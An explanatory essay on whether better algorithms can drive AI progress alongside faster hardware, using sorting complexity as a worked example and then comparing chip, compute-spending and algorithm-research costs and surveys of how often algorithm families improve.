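# Can Better Algorithms Drive General AI Progress Alongside Faster Hardware?

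## What does it mean to cut the cost of sorting from N^2 to N log N?

Computers can do more than they used to because engineers make chips that perform more operations each second and programmers find methods that need fewer operations for the same job. Artificial intelligence has drawn on both, since training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and either a faster chip or a more efficient method makes training less expensive. Hardware progress is well known through Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Software progress is harder to measure on a single scale, and researchers disagree about how much it could advance AI. Sorting, or putting a list in order, is a standard example of a very large software gain, and mathematicians understand it well enough to say how large the gain was and what its limit is.

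An algorithm is a procedure for solving a problem, exact enough for a machine to follow. Computer scientists compare algorithms for the same job by counting steps. For sorting, a step is usually one comparison, a check of which of two items should come first. The count depends on the input size, N, which here is the number of items on the list. An algorithm that makes 3N^2 comparisons makes twelve times as many as one that makes N^2/4, whatever the size of the list, but both counts quadruple when the list doubles in length. Both algorithms therefore have an asymptotic cost of N^2. Asymptotic cost describes only how the count grows with N, leaving out the fixed multiplier in front, called the constant factor.

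The "log" in N log N grows very slowly. log2 N is the number of times one can halve N before reaching 1. It is 3 for a list of eight items, about 10 for a thousand, about 20 for a million, and about 30 for a billion. Doubling a list from one million items to two million multiplies N log2 N by about 2.1 and N^2 by 4.

### Two ways to sort eight numbers

Insertion sort orders the list 5 3 8 1 7 2 6 4 the way many people arrange a hand of cards. It keeps the left end of the list in order, takes the next number, and compares it with the ordered ones from right to left. It inserts the number just after the first smaller one it finds, or at the start if there is none. Placing the 3 takes one comparison, with the 5. The 8 also takes one and stays where it is. The 1 takes three, with 8, 5 and 3. The 7, 2, 6 and 4 take two, five, three and five, for a total of 20 comparisons.

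On a shuffled list, each new item passes about half of the items already in order, for a total of about N^2/4 comparisons. If the list is in reverse order, each new item passes all of them, and the total is about N^2/2 (28 comparisons for eight numbers). *Quicksort*, a set of Princeton lecture slides by Sedgewick and Wayne, gives the same two figures for the typical and the worst case.

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare invented Quicksort because he needed to sort the words of Russian sentences for a machine-translation project around 1960. According to a Stanford (2008) account, his first idea would have taken time proportional to the square of the sentence's length, and his second became Quicksort. The algorithm picks one item, the pivot, and compares every other item with it, moving smaller ones to the left and larger ones to the right. With 5 as the pivot, seven comparisons turn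 the list into 3 1 2 4, then 5, then 8 7 6. The 5 is now in its final place, and the algorithm never has to compare a number on its left with one on its right. It then repeats the procedure on each side. Splitting the left group around 3 takes three comparisons, splitting the right group around 8 takes two, and the two remaining pairs take one each, for a total of 14 comparisons.

Hoare's own version splits the list without using a second one. *Happy birthday Quicksort!* (Freiberger, 2021) describes it with two index fingers. The left finger moves right until it reaches a number larger than the pivot, and the right finger moves left until it reaches one smaller than the pivot. The two numbers then swap places, and the fingers continue until they cross.

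Fourteen against 20 is not much of a saving. The difference is in how the two counts grow. In one round of Quicksort, each item meets at most one pivot, so a round costs about N comparisons at most. If every pivot fell in the middle of its group, the groups would halve in each round and log2 N rounds would finish the job, for a total of about N log2 N. Insertion sort disposes of only one item per pass, and needs N passes. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, UBC's *The Sorting Lower Bound* (2026), put the contrast as a pair of equations, in which T(N) is the time for a list of N items:

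- T(N) = 2T(N/2) + N, which works out to N log N
- T(N) = T(N − 1) + N, which works out to N^2

Real pivots seldom fall in the exact middle, so the halving argument needs repair. Suppose the pivot is equally likely to end up in any of the N positions, and write C(N) for the average number of comparisons. One round costs N + 1 (the fingers overlap a little), and the rest is the average cost of the two sides over all N positions. Sedgewick and Wayne multiply that equation by N and subtract the same equation for N − 1. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

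C(N)/(N + 1) = C(N − 1)/N + 2/(N + 1).

Applying this repeatedly gives C(N) = 2(N + 1)(1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(N + 1)). The sum of fractions grows like the natural logarithm of N, so C(N) is close to 2N ln N, or 1.39 N log2 N. Uneven pivots therefore require about 39% more comparisons than perfect halving, but the number of comparisons still grows in proportion to N log N.

### Merge sort got there first

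Quicksort, often credited with cutting sorting from N^2 steps to N log N, takes N log N steps only on average. *Implementing Quicksort Programs* (Sedgewick, 1978) gives the simplest bad case, a list that is already in order. If the program always uses the first item as the pivot, every other item goes to the right of it, and each round removes only one item. Quicksort then takes about N^2/2 steps, as many as insertion sort in its worst case, while insertion sort would need only about N steps on this list.

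Programmers have run into this in practice. Sedgewick and Wayne reprint part of a 1993 paper by Jon Bentley and Douglas McIlroy of AT&T Bell Laboratories. In 1991, the pair's colleagues noticed that a sort that should have taken a few minutes had used hours of processor time, and it would have run for weeks if left alone. The list that caused the problem contained values that rose and then fell. Bentley and McIlroy looked for a better routine, but they checked about a dozen Unix libraries and found that every version could easily be driven into N^2 behaviour.

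Choosing the pivot at random makes the bad case so improbable that, according to Sedgewick and Wayne, lightning is more likely to strike the computer. Using the median of the first, middle and last items as the pivot also works on ordinary lists, and cuts comparisons by about 14%.

Merge sort always cuts the list into two equal halves without looking at the items. It sorts each half the same way, then merges them by repeatedly comparing the two front items and taking the smaller. Merging N items takes fewer than N comparisons, and there are about log2 N rounds of merging, so the total stays near N log2 N even in the worst case. *Algorithm Mergesort*, a University of Auckland lecture by Gimel'farb, dates the method to John von Neumann in 1945, about fifteen years before Quicksort.

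Merge sort had already made the much larger improvement, from N^2 to N log N, in 1945. Hoare's Quicksort improved the constant factor. It makes more comparisons than merge sort on average, but it rearranges the list in place and makes better use of the processor's cache. Sedgewick and Wayne estimate that a laptop would take 12 minutes to sort a billion items with Quicksort and 18 with merge sort. That 1.5-fold speedup made Quicksort a fixture of standard software libraries.

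### The gain in years of hardware progress

The size of the speedup depends on the length of the list. The table below assumes that both methods have the same constant factor and divides N^2 by N log N to get the speedup. It then shows how many times hardware price-performance (the computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys) would have to double to provide the same speedup, and how long that would take at two years per doubling.

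| N | N^2 | N log2 N | Gain | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 million | 10 thousand | 100 times | 6.6 | 13 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times | 15.6 | 31 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million times | 25.0 | 50 |

Assuming equal constants somewhat overstates the better algorithm's gain. With the typical counts of N^2/4 for insertion sort and 1.39 N log2 N for Quicksort, the gains shrink to about 18, 9,000 and 6 million times. That takes roughly five years off each row, leaving 8, 26 and 45 years. Changing the constants shifts the result by the same number of years whatever the length of the list, so it hardly matters for long lists.

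On very short lists, the constant factor matters more than the growth rate. Quicksort has some overhead for each group it handles, and Sedgewick found that a program runs fastest if it uses insertion sort for groups of up to about nine or ten items. Any cutoff from 6 to 15 works about as well. The crossover size, above which the asymptotically better method is faster in practice, is therefore very small for sorting.

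Sedgewick and Wayne make the same comparison with machines, setting a laptop that performs 100 million comparisons a second against a supercomputer that performs a trillion, ten thousand times as many. Sorting a billion items with insertion sort would take the laptop 317 years and the supercomputer about a week. With merge sort, the laptop would take 18 minutes. These figures are rough (straight division gives about five minutes for merge sort on the laptop and nearly twelve days for insertion sort on the supercomputer), but under any reasonable adjustment the laptop running merge sort still finishes far ahead of the supercomputer running insertion sort.

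Good algorithms matter more as computers get faster, as Alfred Aho, John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman argued in a 1974 textbook. Videla's *On the speed of Algorithms and Faster Hardware* reproduces their table showing how much larger a problem a computer ten times as fast can solve in the same time. With an N log N algorithm, the problem can be nearly ten times as large. With an N^2 algorithm, it can be only 3.16 times as large, because 3.16 is the square root of 10. With a 2^N algorithm, whose running time doubles with every added item, it can be only about three items larger.

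In an hour, Sedgewick and Wayne's laptop can sort 600,000 items with an algorithm that takes N^2 comparisons, or about 11 billion with one that takes N log2 N. On a laptop ten times faster, the figures are 1.9 million and 99 billion. The faster hardware lets the N^2 program sort about three times as many items, and the N log N program about nine times as many. So in sorting, algorithmic and hardware progress multiply each other, and a better algorithm increases the gain from every later, faster chip.

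### Why nobody can do it again

Sorting methods that rely on comparisons cannot improve further, from N log N steps to N, and the proof is short.

N different items can arrive in N! orders, where N! (N factorial) means N × (N − 1) × … × 2 × 1. A sorting program has to distinguish all of these orders, because each calls for a different rearrangement. One comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k cases. This means 2^k must be at least N!, so k must be at least log2(N!). For example, three items have six possible orders, but two comparisons can distinguish only four cases, so any program needs a third comparison for some orders.

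It remains to see how fast log2(N!) grows. WPI's *Mergers and Acquisitions*, course notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, keep only the larger half of the numbers in the product. There are N/2 of them and each is at least N/2, so N! is at least (N/2)^(N/2), and

log2(N!) ≥ (N/2)(log2 N − 1).

N! is also smaller than N^N, so log2(N!) is smaller than N log2 N. The bound therefore lies between two quantities that grow as N log N, so it grows as N log N too. It applies to every comparison sort, including any not yet invented, and to the average over shuffled lists as well as the worst case.

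For a million items, the lower bound of log2(N!) is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort needs at most about 19.9 million, which is 8% more. Quicksort averages 27.6 million by the formula 2N ln N, about 1.5 times the bound, though including the smaller terms that the formula drops brings it nearer 1.4. A perfect comparison sort would improve on Quicksort by little more than half of one hardware doubling, or about 14 months of progress at the pace in the table. The move away from N^2 equaled 31 years of progress on the same list, a gain that cannot be repeated.

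Programmers can still reduce the constant factor, since running time also depends on how a program moves data around in memory. Math Scholar's *DeepMind program discovers new sorting algorithms* (2023) reports on one AI-assisted attempt. Any routine that sorts by comparisons is still subject to the N log N bound, however good it is. Some fields made their large gains more gradually. A reply in the comments on John D. Cook's blog points out that sorting reached its best possible order quickly, and that it would be a closer parallel to linear algebra if its running time had fallen over the years from N^3 to N^2.5 to N^2.

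A sorting algorithm can get around the bound by not comparing items with each other. Radix sort, which Harold Seward developed at MIT in 1954, does this for items made of digits or letters. To sort five-digit postcodes, a clerk deals them into ten piles by their last digit, stacks the piles in order, deals them out again by the fourth digit, and so on to the first. The postcodes are in order after five passes, so sorting N of them takes 5N steps. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists this among the ordinary ways to get past a complexity result: a general-purpose algorithm is often more general than the job requires, and a specialised one can be faster. Radix sort doesn't work when a program can only find out which of two items comes first. Its advantage also shrinks because longer lists usually need more passes. A million different numbers need at least six digits and a billion need nine,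 so unless many items repeat, the number of passes grows in step with log N.

### Can such gains add up?

A faster chip speeds up sorting, chess and the training of a language model alike, and the next chip multiplies the benefit, whereas merge sort speeds up only sorting. For algorithms to drive general AI progress, large gains would have to keep coming across many separate tasks, or a few would have to come in procedures that most of AI depends on, such as the training of neural networks. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) counts how often leaps like the one in sorting have occurred across a large set of algorithm families.

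Ramez Naam, a technologist quoted by Gwern, argues from asymptotic cost alone that AI self-improvement would fizzle out. He supposes that designing an intelligence is an N^2 problem, so doubling the effort multiplies the reachable N by only the square root of 2, or about 1.41. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies that complexity results often concern the worst case, exact answers and particular algorithms, and leave out constant factors. The history of sorting supports part of that reply. N^2 was the cost of insertion sort and similar methods, and it stopped mattering for long lists once von Neumann had a different method. But sorting also has a minimum cost just below that of his method, and nobody has shown what the minimum is for designing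 intelligence, or even what N would measure there.

The other dispute is over what AI's software gains have consisted of. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* casts doubt on the common view that many inventions each make AI somewhat cheaper and that their effects multiply over the years, much as hardware doublings do. It argues that most of the progress might have come from better training data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a handful of changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing. The benefit of cutting sorting from N^2 to N log N steps also grows with scale, from a 100-fold reduction for a thousand items to a 33-million-fold reduction for a billion.

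If AI's gains behave the same way, they may not be separable from hardware. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that better hardware lets researchers try more ideas, and that people may already have known of better algorithms that had too much overhead for the smaller computers of the time. On either account, some apparent software progress depends on better chips and would slow if hardware progress slowed.

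## What does a hardware speedup cost, and what does an algorithmic one cost?

An AI company can get more out of its computers by waiting for better chips, buying more of the chips already on sale, or finding methods that need fewer operations. The first two are often both called "hardware progress", but better chips depend on engineering and more chips depend mainly on money. OpenAI reported that its computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a 9.5-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over the same two years. So most of the growth came from running more machines, and another factor of about 1.8 came from chips that do more work per watt. Neither figure includes gains from better algorithms, which change what a model can do with a given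 computing capacity.

### Better chips

Chipmakers form transistors using lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the surface, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. Finer patterns generally require light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light, which both air and glass absorb, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

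A factory full of such equipment, called a fab, costs more than $20 billion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* describes a proposal by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to spend $8.6 billion on buildings and $14 billion on tools. TSMC has not committed to the project. If it goes ahead, construction would start in 2027, commercial output in 2031 and full operation in 2032. The budget is relatively low, since Tom's Hardware puts the usual cost of a plant of this generation at $25 billion to $35 billion, for a capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month.

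TSMC's plants in Arizona illustrate the delay. The company announced the project in 2020 as a $12 billion investment, and the first fab reached volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. The second should follow in the second half of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third will not receive its equipment until September 2027. TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in the site, for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Its capital spending across all sites could reach $64 billion in 2026, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026).

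Building a new fab does not by itself make chips better. The Texas plant would open with a process that TSMC has run in volume in Taiwan since late 2025, and by 2031 that process would be at least one generation behind the company's best. Each new process requires research before any plant can use it, and that research has become steadily more expensive.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the increase in research effort behind Moore's law. They divided semiconductor firms' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers, and compared that with the growth in transistors per chip. Since the early 1970s, the growth rate had held at about 35% a year while the effective number of researchers had risen 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed about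 one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s, a decline of roughly 7% a year. Moore's law held because the industry kept doubling its research effort about every ten years. Had the effort stayed flat, each doubling of transistors per chip would have taken longer than the last.

Price-performance is the hardware measure that matters for AI, and it is still improving quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 21 months, slightly faster than the two-year doubling used in the sorting table above. The chips have become more expensive, but their performance has grown faster than their price. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance,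 or about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

Buyers do not always receive the whole gain from better chips. Nvidia earns a high margin on each chip, and most AI developers rent their computing at a price that depends on demand. The podcaster Dwarkesh noted in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (July 2026) that spot rental prices had risen by more than 40% since February. An increase of that size cancels most of a year's improvement in the chips. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, about twice the spot price.

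### More chips

A company that cannot wait for the next generation of chips can buy more of the current one. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, an article on a Swedish business site, gives the 2026 capital spending plans of the four largest cloud and internet companies in kronor. At about ten kronor to the dollar, the plans are roughly $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $140 billion for Meta. The total is more than $700 billion, about thirty times the price of the proposed Texas fab, though not all of it is for AI.

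Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. If better chips contribute a factor of 1.49 a year, then larger budgets, longer training runs and fuller use of the chips have to supply the remaining factor of 3.4. Company spending is consistent with this. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

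This growth cannot last long, since twice as many chips cost about twice as much. The leading AI developers use only part of the world's AI computing, so for a while they can grow by taking a larger share. After that, the whole industry would have to build faster. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and that building faster would require dramatic economic changes. Much of the recent growth in training compute has come from rising spending, which has to level off. Only about a quarter of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) has come from improvements in chips, which are slower.

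### Copying an algorithm

Merge sort fits on one page, so once von Neumann had worked it out, anyone could use it by typing it in. When the maintainer of a software library replaces a slow routine with a faster one, every program that calls the routine speeds up at its next update, and nobody has to buy a machine. A chip design is also a file and just as easy to copy, but a fab must then manufacture every chip, a step that algorithms don't require.

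AI developers copy heavily from each other. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which was made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five itself and took the other 12 from elsewhere. The outside share may be even higher, because developers tend to cite their own work. The most important innovation both models borrowed is the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use.

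How quickly a company can adopt an improvement depends on whether it has to retrain its model. Some improvements calculate exactly the same result more efficiently, for example by moving less data in and out of memory, and engineers can often add them to an existing system straight away. A change to the network's design or training text helps only models trained afterwards. At the leading companies, the wait for the next training run is a matter of months, whereas a fab takes four years or more to build.

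A better algorithm is cheap to copy, but it doesn't spread automatically. Somebody has to notice that it exists, judge that it suits the job, and take the trouble to change a program that more or less works. Merge sort was 46 years old when Bentley and McIlroy found Unix libraries still prone to N^2 behaviour.

### Finding one

Von Neumann and Hoare could show the value of their methods with a little algebra. AI researchers cannot prove in advance that a change to a network's design will lower its error, so they train one model with the change and another without it, and compare them. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so they then have to repeat the comparison at a larger size. These experiments account for most of the cost of algorithmic progress in AI.

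Barnett estimated that cost by adding up the computing behind every model trained for the paper that introduced each innovation. For the transformer, the total was 4 × 10^19 operations, all on one machine with eight P100 chips. To see how little that is today, one can use the method of Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, who convert operations into dollars as follows:

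cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume it is 15% to 35% in pretraining. They also assume a chip that peaks at about 10^15 operations per second and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, all the experiments in the transformer paper would now cost between about $50 and $225.

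Later innovations used far more computation. Barnett found that the number of operations behind each one grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding those that needed almost no arithmetic. Chips improving at 49% a year offset only part of this growth, so the cost of a typical published innovation still rises by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10^24 operations, costing about $2.5 million at the middle of Denain and Wu's assumptions. That is 25,000 times the cost of the transformer experiments, but about one nine-thousandth of the price of the Texas fab.

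It is less clear how much of this computing the researchers needed. Barnett found that those with more powerful hardware also used more operations, so part of the rise may have happened only because more chips were available. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they gave the same mathematical result as an older method and needed no full training run to check. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, required hardware equal to about fifty Nvidia H100s. Barnett also found that even a strict cap, set at the amount of computing used to train OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the catalogue.

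Barnett's figures cover only experiments that were part of a published success. Companies' accounts include the cost of failed experiments, but mixed with much other spending. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
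|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. In all three cases, more than three quarters of the money went to something other than the final runs. Only part of that paid for new algorithms, because it also covered generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI includes "derisking runs" in this spending too, which are rehearsals for a particular training run more than a search for new methods. Chips also sit idle more often during research, so the final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably higher than their share of the dollars shown in the table.

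More recent figures are larger but less detailed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, about five times as much as a year earlier. The filing does not separate final training runs from the rest. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publicly report how they allocate compute, which would reduce the guesswork in such estimates.

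Salaries are the second-largest research cost, after compute. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs together. Most of what these companies spend on research therefore goes to owners and makers of chips.

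A single published innovation can cost a few hundred or a few million dollars, but finding a steady supply of them costs billions. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use would pay for a fab like the Texas one in about two years.

### Who keeps the gain

Chip improvements spread through the market. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, several of which compete with each other, and any of them that can pay can use a better process. TSMC and Nvidia keep part of the gain as profit. A large stock of chips, by contrast, benefits only the company that owns or rents it.

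Algorithms are harder to keep private. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, build this into a simple model of competition between a leading developer, whose training budget grows every year, and a follower with a fixed budget. Hardware improves by a factor g_h a year and software by g_a, and both developers get the benefit. Only the leader's budget grows, by g_i. Starting from the same effective compute C, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, after t years the two have

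- follower: (g_a × g_h)^t × C
- leader: (g_i × g_a × g_h)^t × C

The ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's is g_i^t, which doesn't depend on software progress. If we use the factor of 3.4 worked out above for g_i, the leader would have nearly 12 times the follower's compute after two years. Whether that matters depends on the task. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, the follower eventually catches up, because both approach the maximum. If performance is measured by the length of the job a model can complete, which has no upper limit, the gap can grow forever.

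The model assumes that everyone gets new methods at once. In practice there is a short delay. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open models have often matched expensive proprietary ones within a year, and Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year. Denain and Wu list several ways methods spread. Researchers publish and gossip, competitors study a model's behaviour to work out how it was built, and some train their own models on its answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for that purpose. Just knowing that something is possible also saves followers from spending money on dead ends.

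If followers save compute on experiments in this way, final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% fits barely or not at all. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12% without them. Three companies are too few to settle the question. Followers also have a disadvantage, since those with little compute have trouble running their own experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. All three can use published methods, but MiniMax and Z.ai have far less compute for finding new ones.

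Judging by the sums above, a lead of several months has been worth billions of dollars to companies, enough for them to invest in discoveries that their rivals will have within the year.

### Planning for the next one

Chip buyers can plan years ahead. TSMC expects volume production of its next process, A16, in 2027 and its successor, A14, in 2028, and it plans to adopt a more precise kind of extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2030. Such dates can slip, but companies invest tens of billions of dollars based on them. Nobody could have published a similar schedule for improvements in sorting algorithms. A research budget pays for attempts, and it is hard to predict which will work or how much the successful ones will save.

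Hardware speedups have also been easier to repeat. The semiconductor industry has kept doubling transistor counts for half a century, though the price has risen and physical limits lie ahead. The leap in sorting could happen only once, because sorting by comparison requires a minimum number of comparisons. Nobody has found a similar bound for training neural networks, so there may be room for many more improvements or only a few.

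Algorithmic research in AI also has a hardware cost, because its experiments run on the same chips as everything else. The transformer's experiments would cost so little today partly because those chips have improved so much, which fits Hanson's suggestion that better hardware lets researchers try more ideas. A company short of chips also has to choose between training its next model and looking for a better way to train it, though this constraint may or may not be as tight once AI systems do the research.

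## How often do algorithms improve as much as sorting did?

Until 2021, most claims about the pace of algorithmic progress were based on a few well-known cases, such as the optimisation software that US presidential advisers cited in 2010. Sherry and Thompson, both at MIT, then compiled the histories of 113 problems. They call all the algorithms that solve one problem a family. The comparison sorting family, for example, has 18 algorithms, including merge sort.

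Sherry and Thompson chose the problems from textbooks. They used course lists from 20 leading computer science departments to identify 11 subfields, such as cryptography and bioinformatics, and took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s. This gave them 57 textbooks, because some subfields are too new to have early ones. They included a problem if a textbook author thought it worth discussing and at least one research paper addressed it, which excluded classroom puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They then traced the algorithm families through a total of 1,137 research papers.

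The average family had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after the first. An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case asymptotic running time for the whole problem. Quicksort doesn't count as an improvement even over insertion sort, because both take time proportional to N^2 in the worst case.

### From step counts to yearly rates

To put a number on an improvement, Sherry and Thompson choose an input size, divide the old algorithm's steps by the new one's, and leave out constant factors. They then convert the result into an average yearly rate over a period of t years:

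yearly improvement = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/t) − 1

They count no years before 1940, so that a method from ancient Greece does not pull its family's average towards zero.

One example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list of N positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force solution that adds up every run, which takes N^3 steps. He soon reduced this to N^2, and Michael Shamos reduced it to N log N. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that needs only one pass through the list. At each number, it either extends the current run or starts a new one, whichever gives the larger sum, and it keeps track of the best sum so far. On the list 2, −5, 4, −1, 3, the sums are 2, −3, 4, 3 and 6, so the answer is 6. For a million numbers, going from N^3 to N is a trillion-fold gain. That averages 93%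 a year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, although the whole gain came by 1982.

The survey measures hardware progress from 1978 to 2017 using SPECInt, a benchmark of processor speed. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by the same two researchers, puts the total hardware gain since 1978 at about 50,000-fold, or 32% a year. The price-performance of AI chips has lately improved faster, at 49% a year. Speed per processor and speed per dollar are different measures, but a faster baseline would leave fewer algorithm families ahead of hardware.

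### The spread between families

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, becoming on average more than eleven times faster each year. The results depended heavily on problem size. The last column below applies the survey's formula to sorting, assuming that the best method took N^2 steps in 1940 and N log N in 2019.

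| Input size | Families that beat hardware | Median family, per year | Sorting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 25% |

By this measure, about half of the families have improved at least as fast as sorting. Nearly half barely improved at all, so sorting is towards the lower end of the rest. The comparison slightly favors younger families, because one that began in 1980 needs only about a 200-fold gain to average 15% a year, whereas sorting needed a 50,000-fold gain.

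The median is fragile here because it falls just above the large group of families that hardly improved, so a few more stagnant problems in the sample would bring it close to zero. The overall pattern seems sturdier. In the draft, which covered 128 families, 17%, 30% and 45% improved faster than hardware at the three sizes, and the medians were the same.

Most of the families in the top 14% went from exponential time to polynomial time. An algorithm takes exponential time if each added item multiplies the number of steps, and polynomial time if the steps grow only as a fixed power of the number of items, N, such as N^2 or N^3. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve*, compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. One ten-digit dial has 10 settings, four dials have 10,000 combinations, and fifty have 10^50. A computer ten times as fast can handle only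 one more dial in the same time, so no realistic amount of hardware will open a fifty-dial lock by guessing.

Matrix chain multiplication is one family that escaped exponential growth in running time. The goal is to multiply a row of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) in the order that requires the fewest multiplications of individual numbers. In an example from *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), three matrices measure 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4. Starting with the first two takes 432 multiplications, while starting with the last two takes 280. There are 4,862 possible orders for ten matrices and 1.8 billion for twenty, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. In 1973 S. S. Godbole applied dynamic programming, which solves short stretches of the row first and reuses the answers for longer ones. This takes about N^3 steps for N matrices, or 8,000 for twenty. Hu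 and Shing reduced it to N log N in 1981.

About 31% of the families began in exponential time, and many are still exponential. Sherry and Thompson record no improvement when a new algorithm replaces one exponential method with another. Going from 2^(2N) steps to 2^N is a million-fold gain for 20 items, but at a thousand items, the smallest size in the survey, both methods still need far more steps than any computer could run.

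### Larger problems, larger gains

As with sorting, an algorithm with lower asymptotic complexity gives a larger speedup on larger inputs. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, better algorithms have given a total speedup of 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million, which matches a fall from N steps to log2 N. Sherry and Thompson calculate that improvement in the median algorithm family overtakes hardware improvement only at an input size of about a trillion.

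Whether algorithms or chips have improved faster depends on the job, since realistic problem sizes range from a thousand items to a billion. Hardware also affects the answer because it determines how large a problem people attempt. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, summarises a talk in which Jayson Lynch, another member of the MIT group, said that algorithmic gains depend on problem size and are therefore tied to gains in hardware.

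### Why the gains come in steps

Researchers seldom find an algorithm with a lower time complexity than the best one known for a problem. From 1940 to 2019, a problem whose best algorithm took N^3 time had, on average, a 1.55% chance each year of getting an N^2 algorithm, and the chance of going from N^2 to N was 0.5% a year. At those rates, the average wait would be about 65 years for the first improvement and 200 years for the second. Either improvement cuts the running time by a factor of about N, which is a million for a million items.

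Manufacturers improve processors through many smaller changes, introduced every year or two. A good change in one part of the chip can offset a disappointing one elsewhere. Algorithmic progress can also look smooth when averaged over enough algorithms. Hernandez and Brown note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that progress in one kind of optimisation software looks smooth partly because the measure combines many problems of varying difficulty.

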